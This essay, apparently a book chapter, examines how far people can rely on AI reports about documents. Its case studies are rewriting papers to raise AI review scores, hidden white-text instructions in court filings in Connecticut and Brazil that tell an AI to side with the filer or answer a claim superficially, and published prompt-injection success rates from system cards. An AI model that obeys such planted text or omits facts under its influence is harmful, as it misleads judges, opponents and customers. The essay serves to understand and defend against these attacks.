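Authors can influence an AI review without hidden text by having a language model rewrite the paper. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, giving it each paper and an AI review of that paper. They ran no new experiments, and nobody checked the rewritten papers. Other AI systems then reviewed the new versions. Baumann and colleagues call this *paper laundering*, and it cost about 25 cents per paper.

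The experiment used four sets of rewriting instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for 24 combinations. Rewriting raised the score by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was significant in nearly every combination. The rewritten papers used emphatic words such as "robust" more often, but also cautious ones such as "may". Both rewriting models were from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewing models tended to raise their scores more than Anthropic's did. This fits earlier evidence that models favour text like their own, a bias the editor couldn't detect without knowing which AI had helped with the manuscript.

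The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of wording. One of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to try subverting the reviewing AI, and some rewrites added interpretations that the paper's results didn't support. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that freely rewriting a whole paper mixes changes in content with changes in presentation, and adds that the gain was small.

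Two other studies controlled the content more tightly, and together they make it fairly clear that wording alone can change an AI's verdict. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) raised AI scores by having a model rephrase passages from papers, with instructions not to strengthen, soften or remove any claim. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* used 4,200 versions of 120 ICLR submissions, which differed in rhetorical style but were meant to report the same science. Style still shifted the scores, by an amount that depended on which AI was reviewing and how strict it was.

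People also respond to style, and Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help authors write more readable papers. A clearer paper may deserve a slightly better review. They argue that the difference is scale, because a style that appeals to one human reviewer may not appeal to the next, while a single rewriting method worked on all three AI reviewers.

A text search like Brown's would not detect this kind of steering, nor would comparing the page with the text layer. It may also be within the rules, since conferences commonly let authors use AI to improve their writing. The editor should therefore discount the AI's praise and give its overall score little weight from the start, even without any sign of manipulation.

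However, the studies measured scores, not whether the reviews described the papers faithfully. A reviewing AI might give a polished manuscript an extra half point and still report correctly that all the patients came from one hospital. The editor can test whether wording also changes that kind of statement.

### Testing an AI on documents the reader knows

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some answers later that they can't judge when the expert gives them. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is esoteric when the astronomer makes it, because novices can't judge it, but it becomes exoteric on the day, when they can see whether the eclipse happens. Novices can therefore count how often astronomers turn out to be right. In the same way, people who can't repair a car can see whether it runs after the mechanic has finished.

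The editor can build a track record for an AI by asking it about documents they already know thoroughly, such as their own papers. Every statement about the content of these documents is exoteric from the start, meaning that the editor can check it without waiting for a later event, such as an eclipse, to confirm it.

When testing an AI, the editor should ask the same questions they ask at work, because an AI may answer a narrow question well and still write a poor general summary. They should also list the points a good report must contain before reading the AI's version. This is one of the few ways to catch omissions, because an editor who reads the AI's version first might assume that a missing point was unimportant. A co-author of the dulaglutide trial would have noticed immediately that the summary left out the 26 weeks.

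Recent or unpublished papers make better tests than famous ones, because a model may have learned about a famous paper from other people's descriptions. A few papers with surprising results are worth including, since Zahraei and colleagues found that models were less faithful to claims they disagreed with. The editor shouldn't use other people's confidential manuscripts without permission.

The editor should also keep a separate score for each kind of claim. Suppose that in 20 reports the AI never misstates where the patients came from but exaggerates the conclusion in six. Its record on patients is encouraging, though 20 correct reports are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The six exaggerations are reason enough to stop relying on its account of conclusions.

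People know most about documents in their own field, and the kidney manuscript is outside the editor's. If the AI has reported hospitals and patient numbers correctly in one branch of medicine, it will probably do so in another. Its record of judging statistical methods may not carry over, because the methods differ. The editor's own papers also contain no hidden text, so testing the AI on them can reveal ordinary mistakes but not how it responds to an author's attempts to steer it.

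Goldman allows that if some people have proved their expertise, those they train probably have it too, because they acquire similar knowledge and methods. For the same reason, trust in an AI model may justify a little trust in a new version from the same company. But repeating a few of the tests takes an hour or so and is safer than assuming that nothing important has changed.

The same method can test whether wording affects the AI's report. The editor could write two versions of one of their own papers with identical facts, one in plain language and one in the confident style of a grant application. They could then ask the AI about each version in separate conversations, several times each because answers vary. If the AI praises the confident version more but describes the patients, hospitals and limitations in the same way each time, the editor has some reason to use its descriptions and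 ignore its praise. If the limitations disappear from its account of the confident version, the editor should read that part of every manuscript themselves.

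## A court filing with text the judge cannot see: relying on reports about an opponent's document

Journal editors can usually assume that authors want their papers to be correct as well as published. In a lawsuit, each side writes its filings to win, and the other side has to read them.

Matthew Elliott was suing New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer. On July 24, 2026, he filed a motion for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has failed to take a step the rules require. A clerk had already denied him one. The motion contained instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI system reading it to agree with Elliott and treat the clerk's denial as a mistake. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

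Judge Walter Spader was working on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in the two filings and looked more closely, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling.

On July 31 the judge warned the parties about concealed text and called a hearing. Elliott still hid jokes and a link to a video in new filings, but no instructions to an AI. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge calling this "stunning".

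In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided on August 6, the judge took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott may continue the lawsuit but must bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that the judge considered this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. White text wouldn't print. Pale grey text could, as Elliott has pointed out, and it could remain when a clerk scans the page, but a judge could at least find it on the paper.

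### Elliott's audit

Elliott told the court that the hidden text was an audit. Some earlier orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and Elliott wanted to know whether anybody was reading the filings. In 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott argued that the text could do little harm, because nobody would discover it unless the court used AI, in which case the audit would confirm that it did.

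The judge didn't believe this, and the design of the audit supports his view. Unlike ICML's hidden phrases, Elliott's text contained no instruction to use wording that would reveal an AI's involvement. If the court had granted the motion, Elliott couldn't have known whether an AI had obeyed the text or a person had found the argument convincing.

A denial would have been just as hard to interpret. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. A court that used ChatGPT this way would have passed Elliott's audit. ChatGPT's reply is weak evidence that it noticed the text while deciding, because the reporters had asked a leading question.

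### The Brazilian petition

Judge Spader found no American decision on such conduct and cited one from Brazil, which Sagin describes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. A labour court in Parauapebas decided the case on May 12, 2026. A worker was claiming about R$842,500 in severance, overtime and other pay, and the petition contained an instruction in white text for any AI to answer the claim superficially and not challenge its documents. The defendant had to answer the claim, so the most likely target was the defendant's lawyer. Elliott's text could also have misled opposing lawyers, since many of them now run incoming filings through an AI.

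The Brazilian court did use an AI tool, Galileu. According to a statement from the court that developed it, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden text, alerted the user and kept the text out of its own processing. The judge then examined the passage before deciding what to do. Sagin credits the judge with the discovery, but a paper on the ruling in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026) supports the developers' account.

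We can't infer a detection rate from one success, and the developers had a strong incentive to publicise it. In *Prompt injection stories*, Masnick and Moody mention tests by lawyers in which some models caught hidden text and others didn't.

The defendant never responded to the claim, so the hidden text had no defence to weaken. The judge still fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, about R$84,250. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, but the judge held that this protection doesn't extend to sabotage, and that the attempt was enough to justify the fine. Judge Spader took the same view of attempts, comparing Elliott's text to a concealed lie that its target happens never to read.

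Other Brazilian lawyers have also tried hiding text in court filings. According to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026), an appeal judge in Paraíba refused in June to suspend fines of R$32,800 in a similar case. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined a lawyer R$5,000 over hidden commands in a petition. Courts caught these attempts, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

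### A message that neither the judge nor the opponent receives

About a year before *Elliott*, Schlegel worried that judges and their software might read different documents. He imagined a summary that covers one side's argument at length and leaves out the other's. He also imagined software that approves a defective filing, or moves a case up the queue because hidden text labels it urgent. In those two cases, the judge may not even have a summary to doubt. Schlegel hoped that he was wrong and that court software already removed hidden text.

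Judge Spader compared Elliott's text to an *ex parte* communication, a message from one side to the judge that the other side doesn't know about. Courts forbid these because the other side can't answer an argument it hasn't heard.

The comparison to a private letter from the plaintiff describes the opponent's position fairly but understates the judge's difficulty. A judge who gets such a letter knows who sent it and can refuse to be swayed, but a judge who reads a summary changed by hidden text doesn't know there was a message. Judge Spader's other comparison, to an automated agent that secretly contacts a juror, has the same limitation, because the juror would notice the contact.

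### Why the author's stake matters

An AI's ordinary mistakes about a filing will sometimes help the party who wrote it and sometimes hurt them, but any mistakes the party causes will nearly always help them.

Suppose an AI summarises 1,000 motions and misstates the evidence in 20, with ten mistakes favouring the party who filed and ten going against them. Now suppose that in ten of the other motions, the filer steers the AI into misstating the evidence in their favour. The AI's accuracy drops only from 98% to 97%, but the mistakes that favour the filer double from ten to 20. A judge who knew only the overall accuracy would hardly notice the change.

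A document can be informative even when its author has a stake in what the reader believes. Economists have found that what a reader can learn from a writer who wants to mislead them depends heavily on whether the reader can check what the writer presents.

Paul Milgrom's "Good News and Bad News" (1981) analysed *persuasion games*, in which the interested party can withhold facts but can't fake them. Suppose a homeowner is suing a builder and has a surveyor's report that rates the damage from 1 to 10, with every rating equally likely. The homeowner wants the judge to think the damage is severe, and can file or withhold the report but can't alter it.

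If the judge assumed that a missing report had an average rating, 5.5, every homeowner with a 6 or higher would file theirs. A missing report would then mean a rating from 1 to 5, which averages 3, so homeowners with a 4 or 5 would file too. That lowers the average of the missing reports to 2, so a homeowner with a 3 would file, and then so would one with a 2. Only a homeowner with a 1 has nothing to gain by filing. So a judge who treats a missing report as the worst possible report will learn the truth, even though the homeowner cares only about winning.

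This works only if the judge knows that the report exists. If some homeowners never had a survey, others with poor ratings can keep quiet and appear not to have had one either.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982) deals with claims that a person can make freely and the reader can't check, which economists call *cheap talk*. Suppose the claimant's loss could be any amount from £0 to £100,000, all equally likely. The judge wants to award the exact loss, and the claimant wants £10,000 more than that. The judge can't trust an exact figure, because the claimant would inflate it. But the claimant can credibly say whether the loss is above or below £30,000.

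A judge who hears "below" awards £15,000, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" awards £65,000. A claimant who lost exactly £30,000 would like £40,000, which is £25,000 from either award, so they have no reason to prefer one answer. Claimants who lost less do better with "below", and those who lost more do better with "above", so they have no incentive to lie about which range they are in.

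More generally, let *b* be the claimant's bias as a share of the whole range. In this model the claimant can credibly distinguish at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, *N* is 2. Once the bias reaches 0.25, *N* is 1 and the judge learns nothing from the claim.

Court filings contain both kinds of evidence. Exhibits are more like the surveyor's report, and bare assertions are closer to cheap talk, although lying to a court carries penalties. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even an unsophisticated judge can reach the right decision if the two sides have opposed interests and can each produce the evidence the other left out, which is roughly how an adversarial court is supposed to work.

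### Scepticism about a message you haven't seen

The judge in Milgrom's game draws a conclusion from what the homeowner chose to file. Suppose the judge has only an AI's summary, and it doesn't mention a survey. The homeowner may have left the survey out, in which case the judge should assume the worst. But the survey could also be on page 40, where the AI passed over it. The judge can no longer assume that the homeowner chose to omit the survey, so the inference fails. An ordinary omission by the AI is enough to cause this, without tampering.

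Hidden text may also lead the judge to trust the filing party's words as if they came from a neutral source, just as the manager mistook the payroll company's word for independent advice. The other side can't correct the mistake because it hasn't seen the text, so the safeguard that Milgrom and Roberts described doesn't work.

The judge could treat the whole summary as if the opponent had written it. That would be safe, but it would make the summary nearly useless on disputed points, where the opponent's bias is greatest. The summary is useful there only if the judge has good reason, from a source other than the summary, to think that the opponent influenced it only through the visible text.

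### Signs in the file and its history

Signs in the report itself, such as an apparent warning from Google in a summary of a stranger's email, don't help much here, because a summary steered by hidden text might only make the motion sound rather strong. The document contains better evidence, and the reader has to open the file to find it, though not necessarily read it.

Elliott was found out because these two filings had more white space than Elliott's others. Blank patches are common in legal documents and mean little by themselves, so someone who had seen only one of the two might not have been suspicious.

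A mismatch between the displayed page and the extracted text is more informative. Sagin advises lawyers to copy all the text in an opponent's PDF into a plain text editor, where white text turns black. This takes a few seconds. Bush and Gray (2026) recommend a similar comparison in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. Some mismatches are innocent, so the reader should read the extra text. Garbled letters suggest a poor scan, but an instruction to an AI about whom to agree with has few innocent explanations. Judge Spader treated the hiding itself as evidence of bad intent, reasoning that Elliott could have used visible text to address the court's use of AI.

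Copying and pasting the text won't reveal words that are part of a picture, though a model that receives page images might still read them. It also won't show that a passage in ordinary black type is forged.

The reader should also ask where the document came from. A brief has a named author, but the exhibits attached to it can come from almost anyone. Judge Spader warned lawyers about witness statements, expert reports and documents that an opponent hands over before trial. Bush and Gray give an example from patent law, where a competitor can submit a document directly to an applicant's file. The competitor wants the patent to be as narrow as possible, so even the applicant's own file can contain text from someone with a motive to mislead. When the author of a document is unknown, the reader can't tell which of its claims most need checking.

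Every litigant wants to win, so a reader can't use motive to tell one filing from another. But that motive makes an odd blank patch in a motion more suspicious than the same patch on a council's bin collection page. The Brazilian fines all fell on lawyers, so we can't assume that the threat of losing a licence makes lawyers safer authors than people like Elliott.

None of these signs is conclusive, and a wrong accusation could harm an innocent party. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, suggests asking the party about hidden text before fining them for an offence against the dignity of the court. It also includes a ready-made prompt for having an AI draft the party's condemnation, with the maximum fine, if it finds such text, whereas Galileu only reported what it had found and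 where. Using that prompt seems unwise, because an AI that mistook a scanning fault for an attack would also give the judge a fully drafted punishment.

### Whether a judge has to read

Suppose a court's AI reported on motions as faithfully as the court's best clerk, and the court's software removed all hidden text. Some people would still think the judge should read each motion, even though the risk of error would no longer be much of a reason to do so.

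Their best argument is that a court owes the parties a hearing as well as a correct decision. A coin that always happened to land on the right side would decide every case correctly, but the losing parties would not have had a hearing. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock dealers, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Elliott's audit was a poor excuse for hiding text, but someone who gets a one-word denial can fairly ask whether anybody read the motion.

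In the CONPEDI paper, Newton Pereira Ramos Neto and two co-authors make a related argument based on Brazilian rules that require human supervision of AI in courts. They argue that if hidden text works without anyone noticing, this proves that the court accepted the AI's output uncritically. They consider this worse than the lawyer's misconduct because the court itself has failed in its duty.

That depends on what supervision means. The Minas Gerais guidance tells judges' staff to read all AI output critically, and says that this neutralises any hidden instructions that get past the filters. But Gibney's altered invoice produced summaries with nothing odd in them, so staff could read such a summary with great care and still be misled. The hidden text's success wouldn't prove that they had been careless, only that they had checked the summary instead of the filing. Supervision protects the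 parties only if somebody reads the filing.

One reply is that courts can't read everything. Sagin cites official figures from 2023 that put the number of cases in Brazil's national repository at about 144 million. If a court insisted on reading every page, people could wait years for a decision, which is also unfair to them. Judges have never worked that way. For decades, most US Supreme Court justices have relied on a pool of clerks, in which one clerk writes a memo about each petition for all the justices in the pool. *Morgan* itself allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence.

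The reply shows that the judge needn't personally read every page, but it leaves open whether someone at the court must. When a clerk writes the memo, someone who answers to the court has read the party's argument, and the judge can ask the clerk what the memo left out. If an AI writes it and the judge reads only the memo, no person at the court has considered the argument. It would be reasonable to require someone at the court to read whatever a party submits for decision, and to require the judge to read the passages the decision depends on. The AI could still find those passages, check citations and sort the cases by subject.

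Some courts may lack the resources even for that. They could at least tell the parties when only an AI has processed a filing, and let them ask for a person to read it. Litigants have little chance of finding this out themselves. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court held that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record.

The duty doesn't cover everything a judge consults. Judge Spader read the Brazilian ruling in a translation by Google's Gemini. This was consistent with his statement that judgment "can never be delegated to a machine", because the ruling wasn't Elliott's argument or the defendant's, its author had no stake in the Connecticut case, and Judge Spader cited it only as an illustration.

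Opposing lawyers are in a different position because their duty is to their own client, and they don't owe the other side a hearing. If an AI's reports served the client better than a tired colleague's reading, relying on them wouldn't betray that duty. But Bush and Gray warn that lawyers who fail to screen incoming documents or verify important output may breach their duty of competence. Sufficiently accurate reports could in principle replace a lawyer's reading, and how much to read depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

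However, the report has to be accurate about the document itself. eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* describes asking ChatGPT to summarise the *Elliott* ruling. According to the summary, one of Elliott's hidden links led to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. The ruling mentions only a Nosferatu video, not SpongeBob. The link did lead to a SpongeBob scene featuring Nosferatu, so the summary was right about the video, but a lawyer who repeated the summary in court would be attributing to Judge Spader something he never wrote.

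## A contract summary that mentions no exit fee: calculating what the report is worth

ChatGPT's summary of the *Elliott* ruling added something the ruling didn't contain. People also rely on what a summary leaves out, often without noticing.

Suppose a café owner is about to sign a three-year, 40-page contract to rent a coffee machine. The owner expects to sell the café next year, so a fee for ending the contract early would matter. They ask an AI assistant to list every payment the contract could require from the café. The assistant lists the monthly rent, a deposit and a charge for missed service visits. It doesn't mention an exit fee, so the owner concludes there isn't one.

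The summary may mention no exit fee because the contract has none, because the assistant missed it, or because the supplier planted text that made the assistant leave it out. The owner would see the same list in each case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulated assistants that left items out of summaries that otherwise looked normal. The owner can still estimate how likely each explanation is and decide whether the contract is worth reading.

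### When silence is evidence

The owner is making what historians call an *argument from silence*, inferring that something probably didn't exist or happen because a source doesn't mention it. Such arguments can fail. Pliny the Younger saw Vesuvius erupt in AD 79 and described it in two letters, neither of which mentions Pompeii. He was writing about his uncle's death and his own escape, so his silence is no evidence that the town survived. In their handbook of historical method (1898), Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos accepted the argument only where the writer had meant to record every fact of the relevant kind and had known them all.

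Sanford Goldberg applies a similar test to everyday beliefs in "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now" (2011). Someone who has heard nothing about the prime minister resigning may conclude that the prime minister is still in office, if they would have heard about a resignation. This requires a source, such as the news, that would have found out and reported it, enough time for the report to appear, and a hearer who would have come across it. For the café owner, the main condition is that the assistant would have reported any exit fee in the contract.

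This condition can fail without any tampering. The software may have dropped some pages, or the contract may call the fee a "settlement of outstanding rentals" and the assistant may not recognise it as a fee. Because the owner asked for every charge, the lack of any mention of an exit fee is fairly strong evidence that there isn't one. If they had asked for a three-sentence summary, a good assistant could have left the fee out, as Pliny left out Pompeii, because the request didn't call for it.

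The fee may be in a document the assistant was not given, because contracts often refer to other documents, such as standard terms on the supplier's website. The assistant's list would then be a faithful report of the 40 pages, but the owner would still owe the fee. The owner should therefore ask which other documents the contract refers to and give those to the assistant too.

### What a report does to trust in its source

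Goldberg's condition is either met or not, but an assistant reports a fee with some probability. Bayesian reasoning can account for this because it represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them according to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used this method to model someone who is unsure both whether a claim is true and whether the source making it is reliable. Let *h* be the probability, before the report, that the claim is true, and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source makes the claim if it is true and not otherwise. An unreliable one pays no attention to the truth and makes the claim with probability *a* in either case. After the report, the two probabilities become:

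- claim true: *h*[*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)] / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]
- source reliable: *hr* / [*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose the owner is 90% confident that the assistant is reliable, and *a* is 0.5. The assistant reports that the café can cancel at any time and get back all the rent it has paid. If the owner gave that a 5% chance before the report, they should give it a 50% chance afterward, but their confidence in the assistant should drop from 90% to 47%. If the assistant had instead reported something the owner already thought 95% likely, such as that the supplier may inspect the machine, that confidence would have risen to 94%. In this model, a report raises trust in the source when *h* is greater than *a* and lowers it when *h* is smaller.

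People seem to reason roughly like this. In experiments published in 2018, Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and two colleagues found that participants, without being prompted, revised their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was.

The habit has a danger, though. Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow used simulations in "How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?" (2018) to compare judging sources by outcomes with judging them by how well their claims match one's expectations. An owner who judged by expectations, and wrongly assumed that coffee machine contracts never have exit fees, would trust the assistant a little more each time it missed a fee.

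Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner also applied the Bayesian approach to silence in "James Is Polite and Punctual (and Useless)" (2013). If a teacher's reference for James, a would-be mathematics student, says only that he is polite and punctual, the reader infers that he is bad at mathematics. The inference depends on the teacher knowing how good James is at mathematics and wanting to help him. If the teacher had only taught him swimming, the silence about mathematics would be much weaker evidence that he is bad at it.

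Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't quite fit the café owner's problem, because their unreliable source makes the claim equally often whether or not it is true. An assistant that occasionally misses clauses is more likely to mention no fee when the contract has none, and a supplier has a reason to plant text only if there is a fee to hide. The owner needs a calculation that treats accidental omission and manipulation separately.

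### Calculating the chance of a fee

The calculation uses three numbers. Let *c* be the chance, before the owner asks the assistant, that a contract like this has an exit fee. Let *e* be the chance that an unmanipulated assistant omits a fee that is there. Let *m* be the chance, when there is a fee, that someone manipulates the assistant into omitting it.

If the contract has a fee, the assistant can fail to mention it for two reasons. Either someone successfully manipulates the assistant, with probability *m*, or nobody does and the assistant misses the fee anyway, with probability *e*(1 − *m*). So the probability that the contract has a fee and the assistant doesn't mention it is *c*[*e*(1 − *m*) + *m*].

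If the contract has no fee, the calculation assumes that the assistant never invents one, so it is always silent. The chance of no fee and silence together is 1 − *c*. The chance of a fee given silence is the first of these divided by their sum:

*c*[*e*(1 − *m*) + *m*] / (*c*[*e*(1 − *m*) + *m*] + 1 − *c*)

Suppose that one in five such contracts has an exit fee and the assistant misses one fee in 20 through honest error, so *c* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.05. These figures are illustrative. The studies of research summaries don't give an omission rate for contracts, and the rate could be much higher when someone asks for a short summary.

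On these figures, 200 of every 1,000 contracts have a fee and 800 don't. If nobody manipulates the assistant, it misses ten of the 200 fees, so its summaries of 810 contracts mention no fee. Ten of those 810 contracts have one, so a summary that mentions no fee reduces the chance of a fee from 20% to about 1.2%.

Now suppose *m* is 0.2, so suppliers hide 40 of the 200 fees. The assistant misses one in 20 of the other 160, or eight. Its summaries now mention no fee for 848 contracts, and 48 of those (5.7%) have one. With *m* at 0.002, the figure is 1.3%, barely more than with no manipulation.

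The assumption that the assistant never invents a fee makes little difference. With no manipulation, if it invented one in 2% of the contracts without a fee, the chance of a fee when the summary mentions none would rise only from 1.23% to 1.26%. The owner would also look for the invented fee in the contract and find the mistake.

A more accurate assistant helps much less when manipulation is common. If *m* is zero, cutting the honest omission rate from 5% to 1% reduces the chance of an unreported fee from 1.2% to 0.25%. If *m* is 0.2, the same improvement reduces it only from 5.7% to 4.9%, because suppliers have hidden most of the unreported fees. So an assistant's good record on untampered contracts would give little reassurance to someone dealing with dishonest suppliers.

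As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, the report also changes how much the owner should trust the assistant. With *m* at 0.2, the chance that someone has successfully manipulated the assistant rises from 4% before it answers (40 contracts in 1,000) to 4.7% after it mentions no fee (40 in 848). This unsurprising answer slightly lowers the owner's trust, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's model an unsurprising answer usually raises it. The results differ because this assistant's only mistakes are failures to mention a fee, so reporting a fee would have shown that nothing had gone wrong.

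Suppose the owner then reads the contract and finds a fee on page 31. With *m* at 0.2, the chance that someone manipulated the assistant is 40 in 48, or 83%. With *m* at 0.002, it is 4%, and the assistant almost certainly missed the clause by mistake. The owner would therefore need evidence beyond the omission, such as hidden text in the file, to justify accusing the supplier.

### Whether to read the contract

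Reading takes time or money, so the owner shouldn't read every contract that might contain an unreported fee. A simple rule is to read when the chance of a fee, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of reading. Suppose an unnoticed fee would cost the owner £10,000, and reading the contract would cost £200 in the owner's time or a solicitor's charges. The owner should then read it if the chance of a fee is above 2%.

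| Chance of successful manipulation (*m*) | Chance of a fee despite silence | Expected loss from not reading | Worth £200 to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | £123 | No |
| 0.002 | 1.3% | £128 | No |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | £566 | Yes |
| 1 | 20% | £2,000 | Yes |

The last row is the worst case, in which suppliers hide every fee successfully. The summary's silence is then no evidence about fees, so the chance of a fee stays at 20%, where it was before the owner asked. It can't go higher because, under the model's assumptions, silence never makes a fee more likely.

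The answer changes from no to yes when *m* is about 0.033, so the owner only needs to judge whether suppliers successfully hide more than about one exit fee in 30 from assistants like theirs.

Manipulation affects the decision only if an unnoticed fee would cost between £1,000 and £16,200. If the fee would cost more, the honest omission rate alone makes reading the contract worthwhile. If it would cost less, reading isn't worth £200 even when the summary is useless.

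The prior chance of a fee can matter as much as manipulation. If half of all coffee machine contracts had an exit fee, the chance of one when the summary mentions none would be 4.8% even with *m* at zero, and the owner should read the contract. The prior chance is also easier to find out. Other café owners or a trade association could probably say how common exit fees are, but nobody in the trade is likely to know how often suppliers manipulate assistants.

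The rule assumes that someone who reads the contract will find the fee and can then negotiate or refuse to sign. If the supplier never changes its terms and no other supplier will deliver a machine, finding the fee saves nothing. The rule also assumes that a one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000 is as bad as a certain loss of £1,000. A café that couldn't survive a £10,000 loss should treat that chance as worse than a certain £1,000 loss.

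The calculation also covers only the exit fee, but someone who reads all 40 pages may find other unwelcome clauses. With no manipulation, the expected loss from the exit fee is £123. If other unreported clauses, such as automatic renewal or a right for the supplier to raise the rent, added £80 to the expected loss, the total would be £203 and reading would just be worthwhile. The owner should add up the expected losses from all the clauses they care about before deciding whether to read the contract.

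Instead of reading the whole contract, the owner could spend a minute or two searching the file for words such as "early", "terminate" and "outstanding". Suppose this search finds seven in ten of the fees that the assistant left out. If *m* is 0.2 and the search finds nothing, the chance of a fee drops from 5.7% to 1.8%, just below the 2% at which the full reading becomes worthwhile. The search would work less well if suppliers who manipulate assistants also give their fees unusual names, and it wouldn't work on a scanned contract with no text layer.

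### Published attack rates

The owner knows least about *m*. It helps to split it into two parts, *m* = *t* × *s*, where *t* is the chance that a supplier with an exit fee tries to hide it from AI assistants and *s* is the chance that the attempt works on the owner's assistant. If 40% of such suppliers tried and half of the attempts worked, *m* would be 0.2. If 2% tried and a tenth of the attempts worked, it would be 0.002.

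AI companies publish figures that look like estimates of *s*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a test of indirect prompt injection from the security company Gray Swan. The test uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models, in 28 scenarios where an AI agent does a job such as writing code or operating a computer. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

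A single attempt by an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has results on a larger version of the test, with 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about a third higher than in July, probably in large part because the set of attacks had changed. For the same reason, we can't compare Astra's 8.5% directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 without its additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

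Even a single document can give very different failure rates for the same model. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. The 0.21% is an average over individual attacks, whereas the 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the two tests used different attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). An owner who uses one of these needs figures for that model, because a stronger model isn't always harder to manipulate. In a test of agents using a web browser without safeguards, Anthropic found that 0.93% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5, and 29.7% against Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time. All three used extended thinking, in which the model reasons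 at length before it acts.

### Why an attack rate is not the chance of a hidden fee

These rates shouldn't be used as *m*, because they measure something else and are merely in the same units. If the owner did use them, an *m* of 2.0%, the figure for Opus 5, would put the chance of an unreported fee at 1.7%, and the owner wouldn't read the contract. An *m* of 8.5%, the figure for Astra, would put the chance at 3.2%, and the owner would read it.

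The tests count harmful actions, while the owner is worried about a line missing from the summary. A model may be easier to persuade to leave out a charge, because an omission is less obviously harmful. It could also be harder to persuade, because the owner explicitly asked for every charge. We can't tell which from the published rates.

Some of the best results also depend on defences that would help the owner less. In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios once Anthropic switched on its strongest protection, which inspects incoming content for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The inspection might catch text hidden in a contract, but there is no dangerous action to block when the harm is an exit fee left out of the summary.

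An average over many scenarios can also hide a serious weakness in a few of them. Anthropic tested Opus 5 against an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each scenario. When Opus 5 used extended thinking, the attacks had almost the same success rate in coding (0.56%) as in operating a computer (0.54%). But the coding successes came from 13 of 40 scenarios, while those in computer use all came from one scenario out of 14, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. An owner who knew only the average couldn't tell whether summarising a contract was more like that scenario or the other 13.

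Attackers also adapt. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist those and fail against new ones. So Anthropic also runs tests in which the attacker learns from each attempt. It says these tests favor the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and are more likely to be caught if they try repeatedly.

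Neither limitation protects the café owner much. A supplier can subscribe to the popular assistants, try different versions of the contract in private, and send customers only a version that worked. The supplier may not know which assistant a particular customer uses, but one contract can go to hundreds of customers, and it needs to work on only some of them.

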